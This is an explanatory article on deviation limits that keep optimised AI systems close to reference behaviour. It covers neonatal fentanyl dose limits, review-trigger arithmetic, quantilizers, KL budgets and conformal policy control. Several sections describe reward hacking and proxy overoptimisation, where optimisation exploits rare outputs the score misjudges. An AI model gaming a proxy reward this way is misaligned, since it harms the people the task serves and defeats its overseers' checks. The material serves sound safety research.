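# Limits on how far an optimised AI system may depart from reference behaviour before a human reviews it

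## The parts of a deviation limit

A deviation limit is a rule about how far an automated system may depart from an established way of acting before its output is capped, it returns to the usual action, or a person checks it. Engineers relied on such limits long before machine learning. For example, software in hospital infusion pumps compares each dose with a stored range, and nuclear reactors have protective devices that act when a reading strays too far. The idea now matters for software that learns, such as programs that recommend treatments, language models trained on human ratings, and agents that write and run code.

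The *reference behaviour* is the established way of acting, such as what clinicians did in recorded cases, a drug library's dose range, or the conduct of an earlier model. The new system follows an *optimised policy*, a rule for choosing actions that training or search has shaped to score well on some objective. A hospital benefits from this only when the system chooses differently from the doctors, but those are also the cases where the hospital has the least experience.

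Setting a deviation limit requires choosing a reference, a measure of distance from it, a threshold on that distance, and an action to take when an output crosses the threshold.

### One drug, four choices

Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022) set limits on doses of fentanyl, an opioid painkiller, for the infusion pumps of a newborn intensive care unit in Helsinki, and give the numbers in *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*. A nurse enters the dose on these pumps, but the same limits could apply to an algorithm that recommends doses.

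The reference is the unit's usual range, which for babies of at least 37 weeks' gestation is 0.5 to 2 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per hour (μg/kg/h). The distance is the proposed dose divided by the top of that range. The threshold is 1.1, so a warning appears above 2.2 μg/kg/h. The extra tenth lets a prescriber round a dose without triggering a warning. Choosing the range also takes judgement. For norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure, the usual doses go up to 0.4 μg/kg/min, with 0.5 as a rare extreme. The team took 0.5 as the top of the range, which put the limit at 0.55 instead of 0.44.

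The measure of distance also matters. The pump compares a dose with the top of the range and has no information about the dose the doctor intended for this baby. When the Helsinki team deliberately programmed 96 wrong rates, at two, five and ten times the right one, the pump gave a warning for every tenfold error but for only 70 of the 96 errors overall. If a baby should get 0.5 μg/kg/h and gets 1.0, the dose is double the right one but still well inside the limit.

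Now suppose the system recommends 5 μg/kg/h. The hospital could have chosen any of these responses:

- Cap: the baby gets 2.2.
- Fall back to the reference: the baby gets whatever the unit's protocol gives, say 1.
- Warn: the nurse sees an alert and may carry on.
- Block: nothing runs until someone enters a lower dose.
- Ask a human: the recommendation waits for a doctor.

A cap is a mild response when the system has gone too far in a sensible direction, but a large departure is often a mistake. In the error reports that Kuitunen and colleagues reviewed, five of the six decimal-point errors had produced a tenfold rate. If the 5 should have been 0.5, a cap at 2.2 still gives the baby more than four times the right dose, and nobody checks it. Falling back or asking a human is better in that case. Blocking has a drawback too, since a baby in pain goes without the drug while the staff resolve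 the problem.

### Soft limits, hard limits and the margin

Hospitals tend to combine warning and blocking. Blandford, Furniss and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, describe infusion pump software that stores limits for each drug and clinical location. A *soft limit* triggers a warning that the clinician may dismiss, or *override*, after confirming the dose. A *hard limit* cannot be overridden at the bedside.

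Soft and hard limits differ in strictness and in the information needed to set them. In the newborn unit studied in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019), a soft alert meant that a dose was outside the usual range, and a hard stop meant that it was outside safe limits. Some of the doses that the hard stops caught were 7 to 29 times the maximum. Setting a soft limit therefore requires records of what doctors do, while setting a hard limit requires knowledge of what harms patients. A team can easily have plenty of records but little knowledge of harm. Kuitunen and colleagues set no hard limits in their study because an exceptional patient in intensive care may need more than the usual maximum.

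Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital adds a hard limit for fentanyl at 4 μg/kg/h and that its pharmacologists expect serious harm from 6. The gap of 2 is the *safety margin*, which allows for error. Unless the pump is linked to the patient record, someone has to enter the baby's weight by hand. If they enter 1.2 kg for a baby of 1.0 kg, a displayed dose of 4 is really 4.8, which is still under 6. If they enter 3.5 kg, the displayed 4 is really 14, which no reasonable margin would cover.

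US nuclear rules require the same gap. Under the federal regulations (eCFR), a plant operator must set automatic protective devices so that they correct the problem before the reading passes the safety limit. A margin therefore has to cover the time that protection takes to work, as well as any measurement error.

### Usual for whom

A dose is unusual only in comparison with some set of past cases, the *reference class*. A 70 kg adult on 1 μg/kg/h of fentanyl gets 70 μg an hour. The same hourly amount would give a 3.5 kg newborn 20 μg/kg/h, nine times the soft limit. A limit that compared hourly amounts across the whole hospital would allow the newborn's dose without a warning.

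Dividing by weight removes most of this problem, and it matters even among newborns. With the weaker of the Helsinki unit's two standard solutions, 1.4 mL an hour is within the usual range for a 3.5 kg baby, but the soft limit for a 1 kg baby is 0.44 mL an hour.

Adjusting for weight does not account for every difference between patients. For babies born before 37 weeks, the unit's usual range stops at 1 μg/kg/h, but the library has a single limit of 2.2 μg/kg/h for everyone. A premature baby could therefore get 2 μg/kg/h, twice the highest usual dose for its group, without triggering a warning. A separate limit for premature babies would fix this. But each narrower class contains fewer past cases, and eventually the "usual range" would be based on only a handful of patients.

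### Actions, outcomes and the system's own uncertainty

So far the distance has been between actions, as with an unusual dose. For a learned policy, a natural measure of distance is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable an action is under the optimised policy than under the reference. If the unit's doctors go above 2.2 μg/kg/h for one baby in 200, and the system recommends doing so for one in ten, the ratio is 20. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) build a complete limit from this measure in *Conformal Policy Control*. Their reference is a policy already known to be safe. The threshold is a cap on the likelihood ratio, derived from the *risk tolerance*, the highest expected rate of harm the user declares acceptable. The limit's action is to discard and redraw outputs, which pulls the system back towards the reference.

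Distance in outcomes, such as an unusual blood pressure, can differ from distance in dose. A baby who clears fentanyl slowly can react badly to an ordinary dose, while a baby who has had opioids for weeks may have built up tolerance and do well on a dose that looks alarming. Staff can check a dose before they give it, but they can only measure its effect on blood pressure afterwards. A model can predict the blood pressure in advance, but then the check depends on the model's accuracy.

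A limit can also act on the system's own uncertainty, but a system may be confident in an unusual recommendation. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight language models on recorded human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and films. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it handed a decision to a human. In 201 of 304 comparisons, that estimate was higher than the model's real accuracy. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its actual 78%, but on single conditions its estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. A trigger that relied on self-reported doubt would miss confident mistakes, so for now it makes more sense as an addition to a limit on actions than as a replacement.

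### Why optimisation produces unusual outputs

The *proxy reward* is the score used in training, and the *true reward* is the outcome the designers want. For the dosing system, the proxy might be the pain scores nurses record, and the true reward the baby's recovery. At ordinary doses, lower pain scores go with better recovery. But a dose so heavy that the baby is too sedated to show pain can lower the scores without helping recovery. The hospital's records will contain few such doses, because doctors avoid them.

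Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the general pattern. Early in training, a high proxy reward goes with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs that were scarce in the data behind the score, where the score stops tracking quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of training data in which longer answers were always better. The proxy will then keep favouring longer answers, even when the extra words no longer help. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that this failure is harder to anticipate than the ordinary case in which the top scorer turns out to be merely good, because behaviour changes sharply once optimisation leaves the typical range.

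Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, offers a case small enough to compute exactly. A generator has five possible outputs. The commonest appears half the time and is worthless. The best has a true reward of 0.9 and appears 16% of the time. The rarest appears 0.5% of the time and has a true reward of only 0.1, but the proxy, by mistake, gives it the top score. Optimisation here just means drawing several candidates and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. Wahi's formula gives these averages:

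| Candidates drawn | Proxy reward | True reward | Share of the rarest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 99% |

A little optimisation more than doubles the true reward, but a lot leaves the generator worse than it was with none. By then, nearly all its outputs are of a kind it used to produce one time in 200. A limit on the likelihood ratio would have stopped the decline before that point.

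Wahi also runs the example with the scoring mistake moved, so that the proxy gives its top score to the worthless output that already appears half the time. True reward falls from the second candidate onwards and approaches zero. Yet the favoured output can at most double in probability, so a limit set at a ratio of 3 would never trigger. Limits of this kind do very little about errors within established practice, though they guard against errors far from it.

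### What a threshold lets through

Suppose a system produces 1,000,000 outputs and 1,000 of them are harmful. A *review trigger*, the condition that sends an output to a person, catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 49,950 | 50,750 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 949,050 | 949,250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

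Reviewers get 50,750 outputs, of which 1.6% are harmful. The share is this low, even though a harmful output is 16 times as likely as a harmless one to set off the trigger, because harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. The factor of 16 is the trigger's likelihood ratio, which is unrelated to the ratio between two policies. For half the flags to be right at this rate of harm, it would have to be 999. A trigger that still caught 80% of the harmful outputs would then have to flag fewer than one harmless output in a thousand. Pollanen (2026) works out the general rule in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, for tools that predict violent crime by people awaiting trial, and also proves that rescaling the risk scores does not help, because the cases stay in the same order.

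Hospitals already use triggers that raise many false alarms. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a widely used model that scores patients every 15 minutes for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of 31,951 hospital stays. Of the stays that the model flagged, 14.5% were true cases, or about six false alarms for each real one. When the researchers assessed the predictions hour by hour, which is closer to what a clinician on the ward would see, 4% of the alarms were right, or 24 false alarms for each real one.

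In the example, suppose reviewers stop 640 (80%) of the 800 harmful outputs that reach them. The other 160 go through, along with the 200 that the trigger never flagged, so 360 of the original 1,000 still do harm. Even perfect reviewers would not stop those 200. The 80% figure is probably too high. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who look for something rare drift towards answering "no" and miss more of it. If these reviewers stopped only half, 600 would get through.

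### When a review pays

Reviewing an output is worthwhile when the expected harm avoided outweighs the reviewer's time. The expected harm avoided is the chance that the output is harmful, times the chance that the reviewer stops it, times the size of the harm. In the example, 50,750 reviews stop 640 harmful outputs, or about 79 reviews for each one stopped. At two minutes a review, that is a little over two and a half hours of work. The trigger is worthwhile if a harmful output does more damage than that time is worth.

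By the same calculation, reviewing all 949,250 outputs that the trigger did not flag would stop 160 more harmful ones and would take nearly 6,000 reviews, or about 200 hours, for each one stopped. That would be far too much work for film recommendations. It might well be worthwhile for a newborn's opioid dose, but a person who reads 6,000 harmless doses for every harmful one stopped is unlikely to go on catching 80% of the harmful ones.

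In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's rule, the system hands a decision to a human when its chance of being right falls below 1 minus the ratio of the cost of the human's time to the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the system should act alone only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. Their version assumes that the human is always right and that the system's estimate of its own accuracy is sound, and they prove that a constant bias in that estimate raises the expected cost. The rule also leaves out good outputs that reviewers wrongly reject. If reviewers rejected 2% of the harmless outputs in the example's queue, the hospital would lose 999 good recommendations to stop 640 bad ones.

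The rule doesn't account for whether staff have time to do the reviews. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends converting a trigger's error rates into an expected number of cases before adopting it. Here, 50,750 two-minute reviews would take about 1,700 hours, roughly one person's working year. The hospital would need one more member of staff if the million outputs cover a year, but more than 200 people on eight-hour shifts if they cover a day.

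All of this treats each output as separate, which understates the case for reviewing agents that act in long chains. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose errors spread through later unreviewed actions. If errors don't spread, the best policy is to review every action when the expected harm of an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of a review, and none otherwise. If they do, each extra unreviewed action makes the others more dangerous, and partial review can be best. In one of the paper's examples, the harm per action is only a third of the cost of a review, so no single action would justify a review, but the policy with the lowest total cost still reviews about a fifth of them.

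## What staying close to a reference guarantees

The review calculations started from a given number of harmful outputs. A limit on the likelihood ratio caps that number before any review, and the proof takes one line of algebra.

### A ceiling on harm

Take one situation, such as a particular baby in pain, and list the actions open to the system. Write π₀(a) for the probability that the reference takes action a, π(a) for the probability that the optimised policy takes it, and h(a) for the average harm the action does, which is never below zero. Suppose no action is more than β times as likely under the optimised policy as under the reference. Then π(a) ≤ β × π₀(a) for every action, and

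Σ π(a) × h(a) ≤ β × Σ π₀(a) × h(a).

The left side is the optimised policy's expected harm, and the right side is β times the reference policy's expected harm. If the doctors' doses seriously harm 1 baby in 10,000 and β is 10, the optimised policy seriously harms at most 1 in 1,000.

The team setting the limit needs to know the reference's overall rate of harm, but not which actions cause it. This helps with optimised systems, because their worst outputs are often ones nobody thought to list. If the reference never takes an action, the optimised system can't take it either, since β times zero is zero.

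The result is an upper bound on the optimised policy's harm, and the actual harm may be lower. The policy reaches the bound only if it makes every harmful action β times as likely, and a policy that shifted towards safer doses would do less harm than the doctors do. But strong optimisation can favour the rare outputs that the proxy scores wrongly, as happened with Wahi's generator, so it is prudent to plan for the upper bound.

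### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an optimisation method with this ceiling built in. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the work, which Taylor presented in 2016. Taylor's *quantilizer* ranks the reference's actions by expected score, then picks at random from the best fraction q of them, weighting each action by how often the reference takes it.

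Suppose, using invented numbers, that the doctors choose among four doses of fentanyl for a certain kind of baby. The proxy rewards low pain scores, so it favours higher doses. Only the highest dose ever does serious harm, to 1 in 50 of the babies who receive it.

| Dose (μg/kg/h) | Doctors | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Always the top-scoring dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
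| 2 | 19.5% | 95% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 100% |
| Babies harmed | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |

The best tenth of the doctors' choices consists of all the 5s, which are 0.5% of choices, and enough 2s to make up the other 9.5%. Picking only from that tenth makes any dose wholly inside it ten times as likely. The probability of a dose partly inside it is multiplied by less than ten, and doses below it are never picked. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so the quantilizer has the same ceiling with β = 1/q. According to MIRI, the expected cost is at most 10 times the reference's when q is 0.1, and at most 100 times when q is 0.01.

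Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best policy under such a cap. If each action has a maximum probability, the highest expected score comes from giving the top-ranked action its maximum, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 100%, which is what a quantilizer does.

Drawing n candidates and keeping the top scorer, as in Wahi's example, also has a cap, at β = n. An output can win only if at least one of the n draws produces it, and the chance of that is at most n times its usual probability. This is why the probability of Wahi's rarest output rose from 0.5% to about 4% with 8 candidates.

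In practice, quantilizers have beaten plain optimisation more reliably than they have beaten plain imitation. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested them on three computer games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley to a finishing line, but the score rewarded being far to the right, on the wrong hill. Systems trained on the flawed scores did badly at the real task in all three games, and quantilizers built from human play did better. But a system that copied all the human play did somewhat better than the quantilizers in two of the games. In the third, which involved a hopping robot, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained on the top-scoring demonstrations, so they only approximated the policy in the proof.

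A quantilizer also gains more when more of the top-scoring actions are good. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a small grid in which one tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, while each good tile showed 0.9 and was worth 0.9. An ordinary learning program settled on the false tile and averaged a true reward of about 0.01. A quantilizer that chose at random among high-reward tiles averaged 0.38 when there was one good tile and 0.74 when there were four, though results varied widely between runs.

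### A limit on the average

Developers who train language models on human ratings usually limit the KL divergence instead. This is the average natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio over the actions that the optimised policy takes, measured in nats.

A cap of β on the ratio also keeps the KL divergence, which is an average of the log ratio, at or below ln β. The quantilizer in the table has a KL divergence of about 1.6 nats, below its limit of ln 10, or about 2.3. A limit on KL divergence does not cap the ratio, however. A policy whose only limit is a KL divergence of 2.3 nats could give 5 μg/kg/h to about 56% of the babies instead of 5%, and would then harm about 1 baby in 90.

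If the reference takes an action with probability p and the optimised policy always takes it, the likelihood ratio is always 1/p, so the KL divergence is ln(1/p). For the 5 μg/kg/h dose, which the reference gives with probability 1 in 200, this is ln 200, or 5.3 nats. A divergence of 10 nats is enough to make an event certain when its reference probability is about 1 in 22,000, and 20 nats is enough when it is about 1 in 485 million.

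Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, trained a language model with budgets of 10 and 20 nats for a conversation of up to 256 tokens, the word fragments that the model processes. Although 10 nats averages only 0.04 per token, a policy can use most of the budget in its first few replies to start an unusual pattern. Continuing the pattern then uses very little of the budget, because the reference model predicts each token from the text so far. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total budget rather than the amount per token.

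An event can do damage even if it remains unlikely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives r × ln(r/p) as the approximate KL divergence needed to raise an event's probability from a very small p to a larger but still small r. Raising a one-in-a-billion event to one in a thousand takes about 0.014 nats, although the event becomes a million times as likely.

They also prove that a policy can exploit this whenever the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the reference produces an output with a scoring error above t with probability 1/t². A policy that produces such outputs with probability 10/t raises its average score by about 10. Its KL divergence from the reference is less than 0.1 nats for t = 1,000 and less than 0.0002 for t = 1,000,000. The divergence approaches zero as t grows, but the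 gain in score stays the same, and the outputs need not be any better than the reference's. If the probability of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 nats at either value of t.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. They searched for text that the Starling reward model would score as highly as possible, and calculated that using the best result 1% of the time would mean a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.026. Their guarantee of good results with light tails also requires errors in the reward to be independent of true quality, which they say is probably untrue in practice. A cap on the likelihood ratio needs neither condition. With a cap of β = 10, an event with a one-in-a-billion chance under the reference can rise to at most one in a hundred million.

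KL divergence does have one strength, which the ratio cap shares. No finite KL budget lets a policy take an action the reference never takes, because the divergence would be infinite. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with *total variation distance*, which measures how much probability has moved from some actions to others. A 5% budget on this distance would let a policy do something the doctors never do for one baby in 20. Cohen and colleagues also prove that under a total variation limit, only the actions with the highest expected proxy reward become more likely, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy.

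### Penalty, budget or floor

A designer who has chosen how to measure distance from the reference can limit that distance with a penalty or a fixed budget, or can require a minimum level of performance without limiting actions directly.

With a penalty, training maximises the reward minus a weight λ times the KL divergence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this rule, which takes each action with a probability proportional to π₀(a) × e^(R/λ), where R is the action's reward. In the fentanyl example, the doctors give 2 μg/kg/h 39 times as often as 5 μg/kg/h. If the proxy scores these doses at 0.8 and 1.0, and λ is 0.1, the optimised policy gives 2 only about five times as often as 5. If the score for 5 rises to 2.0 and λ stays at 0.1, the policy gives 5 about 4,000 times as often as 2.

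How far a penalty lets the policy move depends on the size of the rewards it finds, which the designer may not know in advance. If rewards always lie between 0 and 1, no action can become more than e^(1/λ) times as likely as under the reference, but for a penalty weight of λ = 0.1 that is already a factor of 22,000. When Cohen and colleagues trained a system with a fixed penalty, the penalty no longer restrained it once it found a strategy with a high enough reward. When they raised the penalty enough to restrain it, the system never learned anything. They switched to a fixed budget, which the system's architecture enforced whatever the reward.

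A budget fixes the allowed distance from the reference, but it is hard to choose because 10 nats do not correspond to any particular rate of harm. It also does not determine how the policy uses that distance. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a capped policy trained on a heavy-tailed proxy would tend to sacrifice real quality for more extreme proxy scores, but they base this on a simple model and did not observe it in training.

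A floor limits a system's results but not its choice of actions. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) studies a company that wants to try new strategies while keeping its revenue above a baseline at all times. In a *bandit* problem, a learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and can learn about an option only by trying it. In the usual conservative version, described in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020), the learner's total reward must always be at least a set fraction of what the default option would have earned by then.

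Suppose an online shop's usual page earns 100 a day, and the shop's total earnings must stay at or above a floor of 90% of what that page would have earned. After nine days on the usual page, the shop has earned 900, which is also the floor for ten days, so on the tenth day it can try a page that might earn nothing. If its trials find a page that reliably earns 130, each day on that page adds 40 to the surplus above the floor instead of 10. The shop can then risk a day with no earnings after three days on the better page, instead of nine on the usual one.

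*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) describes the procedure. In each round, the algorithm works out which option a standard learning rule would try, usually a promising one with little data. It tries that option if the floor would still hold, and otherwise uses the default. Because it can only estimate the options' rewards, a careful version counts past gains at the low end of their plausible range. Wu and colleagues proved that their algorithm for stable rewards is close to the best possible. The floor appeared to reduce total reward more when the options' rewards could change in any way.

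Offsetting losses with earlier gains makes sense for a shop, but it is harder to defend in a hospital, where a floor on the running total would allow many slightly better outcomes to offset one very bad one. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter floor, under which the expected reward of every action must reach the set fraction of the baseline's, so earlier gains cannot make up for a worse action later. Any error in the proxy reward affects both kinds of floor, as when a baby's pain scores are low because the baby is over-sedated.

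Research on *safe policy improvement* uses recorded data to apply a performance floor before deployment. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lets the user choose a minimum performance and an acceptable chance of falling below it. The method learns a candidate policy from some of the records, tests it on the rest, and returns no policy if the candidate fails. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) checks individual actions. If the records contain too few examples of an action, the new policy takes it exactly as often as the reference does, and the method optimises only over the other actions. If the threshold were 20 examples and the doctors had given 5 μg/kg/h to 5 babies out of 1,000, the system would go on giving that dose to 0.5% of babies, however well the dose scored.

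### What the proofs assume

The ceiling is a multiple of the reference's harm, so a more harmful reference gives a weaker guarantee. If current practice harms 1 patient in 20, a cap of β = 10 allows harm to half of all patients, and a cap of β = 20 allows harm to all of them.

The algebra also requires that harm is never negative. If the team measures net benefit instead, a rare action that does great good can make up for the damage done by common ones. An optimised policy can drop the rare action and lose that benefit, because the cap only limits how much more likely actions become. Carey proves more generally that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the proxy can miss unlimited harm but only limited benefit. If it can miss unlimited amounts of both, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

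The probabilities have to be right too. A language model can compute the probability of its own outputs, but a hospital has to estimate how often its doctors would choose a dose. If the estimate for a dose is 1 in 200 and the truth is 1 in 2,000, a cap of 10 lets the system choose that dose up to 100 times as often as the doctors would. Errors this large are most likely for rare actions, where the cap matters most, and a learned model of the reference can make them systematically.

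The proof assumes that an action is equally harmful whoever chooses it. Suppose doctors give 5 μg/kg/h only to babies they know have built up tolerance, and the system can't see this in its data. The doctors' records show harm in 1 case out of 50. If the system gives the dose to the permitted 5% of babies, but chooses other babies and harms half of them, it harms 1 baby in 40 overall, which is 25 times the supposed ceiling.

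The guarantee also requires the environment to stay the same. Prinster and colleagues, who set β from records of safe behaviour, explicitly assume that only the distribution of the system's actions changes. A new drug concentration or a different mix of patients changes how much harm the same recorded dose does, and the likelihood ratio doesn't reflect that change.

The bound covers a whole course of action only if the cap applies to the whole course. An agent that may double the probability of each step can make a particular sequence of ten steps 1,024 times as likely. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Sampling whole plans instead of single steps doesn't automatically solve this. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes a case in which many routes lead to a single falsely rewarded state. Most high-scoring plans pass through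 that state, so choosing among them at random gives little protection. Some researchers therefore limit how often a policy reaches each state instead of limiting its actions.

### What the limit costs

The cap blocks unexpected good actions as well as bad ones. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game became famous. Fan Hui, a professional player quoted by Google Arts & Culture, said that no experienced human would have played it, and that AlphaGo had calculated a one in ten thousand chance of a player choosing it.

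With a cap of β = 100 relative to human play, AlphaGo could have played move 37 at most 1% of the time. To play it every time, it would have needed β = 10,000. At that setting, if the reference does harm once in 10,000 cases, the cap allows the new policy to do harm in every case. A KL budget of 10 nats for the game would have allowed the move, which would have used 9.2 nats, but would have left less than one nat for all other departures from human play.

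Move 37 is famous because it worked, but most moves that a strong player would make once in 10,000 times are probably bad. A capped program could not have told the good rare moves from the bad ones by their rarity. A human reviewer might also have rejected Move 37, since by Fan Hui's account it went against everything that Go players learn.

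## Setting the limit from records of safe behaviour

A hospital can say that it will accept serious harm to at most 1 baby in 1,000, but it can't easily tell which β keeps harm within that tolerance. The ceiling from the previous section gives a cautious β, equal to the tolerance divided by the doctors' own rate of harm. This allows for the worst case, but the hospital can see from its records which actions did the harm, and if the new policy mostly avoids them, the limit can be looser.

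Prinster and colleagues presented a procedure called *conformal policy control* at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It uses records of safe behaviour to calculate how much looser the limit on departure from reference behaviour can be.

### One imaginary case

The procedure extends conformal risk control, which uses a limited number of records to choose a setting. The version in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) applies when a stricter setting can only reduce harm. For example, a system can't increase harm by passing a larger share of doses to a doctor who never makes mistakes.

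Suppose a team has 99 recorded cases and wants the loosest setting that harms at most 5% of future cases. The loosest setting with 5% harm in the records would be a little optimistic, because the team chose it to suit those records. The method therefore adds one imaginary case that always ends in harm. The team can then use the loosest setting that harms at most 4 of the real cases, since 4 plus the imaginary one makes 5 in 100. If the cases come in no particular order, the next real case is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its chance of harm is at most 5%. With fewer than 19 records, the team could not loosen the setting at all, because the imaginary case alone would exceed 5%.

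The proof breaks down if a stricter setting can increase harm. According to *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026), the original method can then fail arbitrarily badly. A cap β on the likelihood ratio has this problem. β changes how often the system gives a baby 5 μg/kg/h of fentanyl, but not whether that dose causes harm. As β rises, total harm may fall at first, as the new policy replaces poor common choices, and rise later, as it takes up dangerous rare ones.

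### From records to a cap

The team starts with a reference policy whose true rate of harm is within the tolerance, and records what the policy does and what harm follows. It then trains the optimised policy on some of these records and uses the rest to set the limit.

Suppose the system chooses among three actions, A, B and C. The reference policy takes them 90%, 9% and 1% of the time, and the optimised policy takes them 10%, 10% and 80% of the time. Only C causes harm, and it does so half the time. The reference policy therefore causes harm in 0.5% of cases, and the optimised policy would cause harm in 40%.

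With β = 5, the method first caps each action at five times its reference probability. For C that is 5%, while A and B stay at 10% because their caps are higher. The three probabilities add up to 25%, so the method divides each by 0.25 and gets 40%, 40% and 20%. C ends up 20 times as likely as under the reference, which exceeds the cap of five times.

| β | A | B | C | C compared with the reference | Cases harmed |
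|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 90% | 9% | 1% | the same | 0.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 5 times | 2.5% |
| 5 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 times | 10% |
| 20 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50 times | 25% |
| 80 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 80 times | 40% |

The lowest setting gives the reference policy, and the highest gives the optimised policy. The ceiling from the previous section holds only when calculated with the final ratio of 20. An engineer who took β = 5 as the largest possible ratio would expect at most 2.5% of cases to end in harm, when the true figure is 10%.

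Conformal policy control avoids this mistake by estimating harm for the policy after renormalising. It weights each record by the action's probability under the capped policy divided by its probability under the reference. At β = 5, a record of C counts 20 times and a record of A counts 0.44 times. Suppose the team has 1,000 records, 10 of which show C, and 5 of those 10 show harm. The harmful records have a combined weight of 100 out of 1,000, so the estimate is 10%. The imaginary case counts as harmful and gets the largest weight any action could have, here 20, which raises the estimate to 120 out of 1,020, or 11.8%.

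The procedure starts at the lowest β and raises it until this estimate reaches the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5%, it stops at a β of about 1.8, where C has a probability of 8.4% and the true rate of harm is 4.2%. Without the imaginary case, it would have continued to 2.2.

The system draws an action from the optimised policy and sometimes rejects it. At β = 5 it always keeps A and B, but it keeps C only one time in 16 (5% divided by 80%). After a rejection it draws again, which gives C another chance and raises its share from 5% to 20%. If the system instead took the reference policy's action after a rejection, C's share would be 5.75%.

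Drawing outputs and rejecting some of them suits language models, which have too many possible outputs for all the capped probabilities to be added up. It takes extra computing time, because at β = 5 the system keeps only one in four draws from the optimised policy. It would keep only one in 20 from the reference, though at low β the reference is usually the more efficient source. A team that changes its tolerance can recalculate β without retraining either policy.

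### Why the search starts at the safe end

A team could instead estimate the harm at every β and take the loosest setting that looks safe, but this can lead it to deploy a policy that does too much harm. Suppose the tolerance is 5%, and 20 candidate policies each actually harm 6% of cases but have a 30% chance of an estimate below 5%. If the errors in the estimates were independent, at least one candidate would look safe 99.9% of the time. Decision theorists call this the *optimiser's curse*. Even if each estimate is right on average, picking the most attractive one favours those that make a policy look better than it is.

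Starting the search at the safest setting removes much of this effect. If the estimates at β = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 3%, 4.5%, 5.5% and 4.8%, the highest setting that looks safe is 4. But the search stops at 3, where the estimate is too high, and the team deploys 2. An estimate that is low by chance at a higher setting has no effect, because the search never reaches it.

The search order alone doesn't guarantee that expected harm stays within the tolerance. Prinster and colleagues construct a counterexample with three cases and four settings, in which expected harm is one and a half times the tolerance. Whichever case they leave out, the other two lead the search to the setting where the missing case does the most harm. This happens because a single record can change which setting is chosen, and harm can change sharply from one setting to the next.

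Their theorem therefore includes a term for stability. Write α for the tolerance, B for the largest possible harm in one case, and ε for the average relative change in β when one record takes the place of another. Then

expected harm ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε.

If harm is yes-or-no, B is 1. With a tolerance of 5% and a β that typically moves by 2%, the bound is 6.9%. The theorem requires that the reference be within the tolerance and that every action open to one policy be open to the others. It makes no assumption about how the optimised policy was trained.

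A cap on the likelihood ratio helps because a small increase in β can't make harm jump. Raising β by 10% changes the probability of any action by a factor of at most 1.1, whatever the two policies are. The chosen β can still vary a lot when there are few records. In the three-action example with 100 records, only one shows action C. The search stops at a β of about 0.34 if that case ended in harm and 1.1 if it didn't. With 1,000 records, changing one of the five harmful cases to a harmless one moves β from 1.8 to 2.2.

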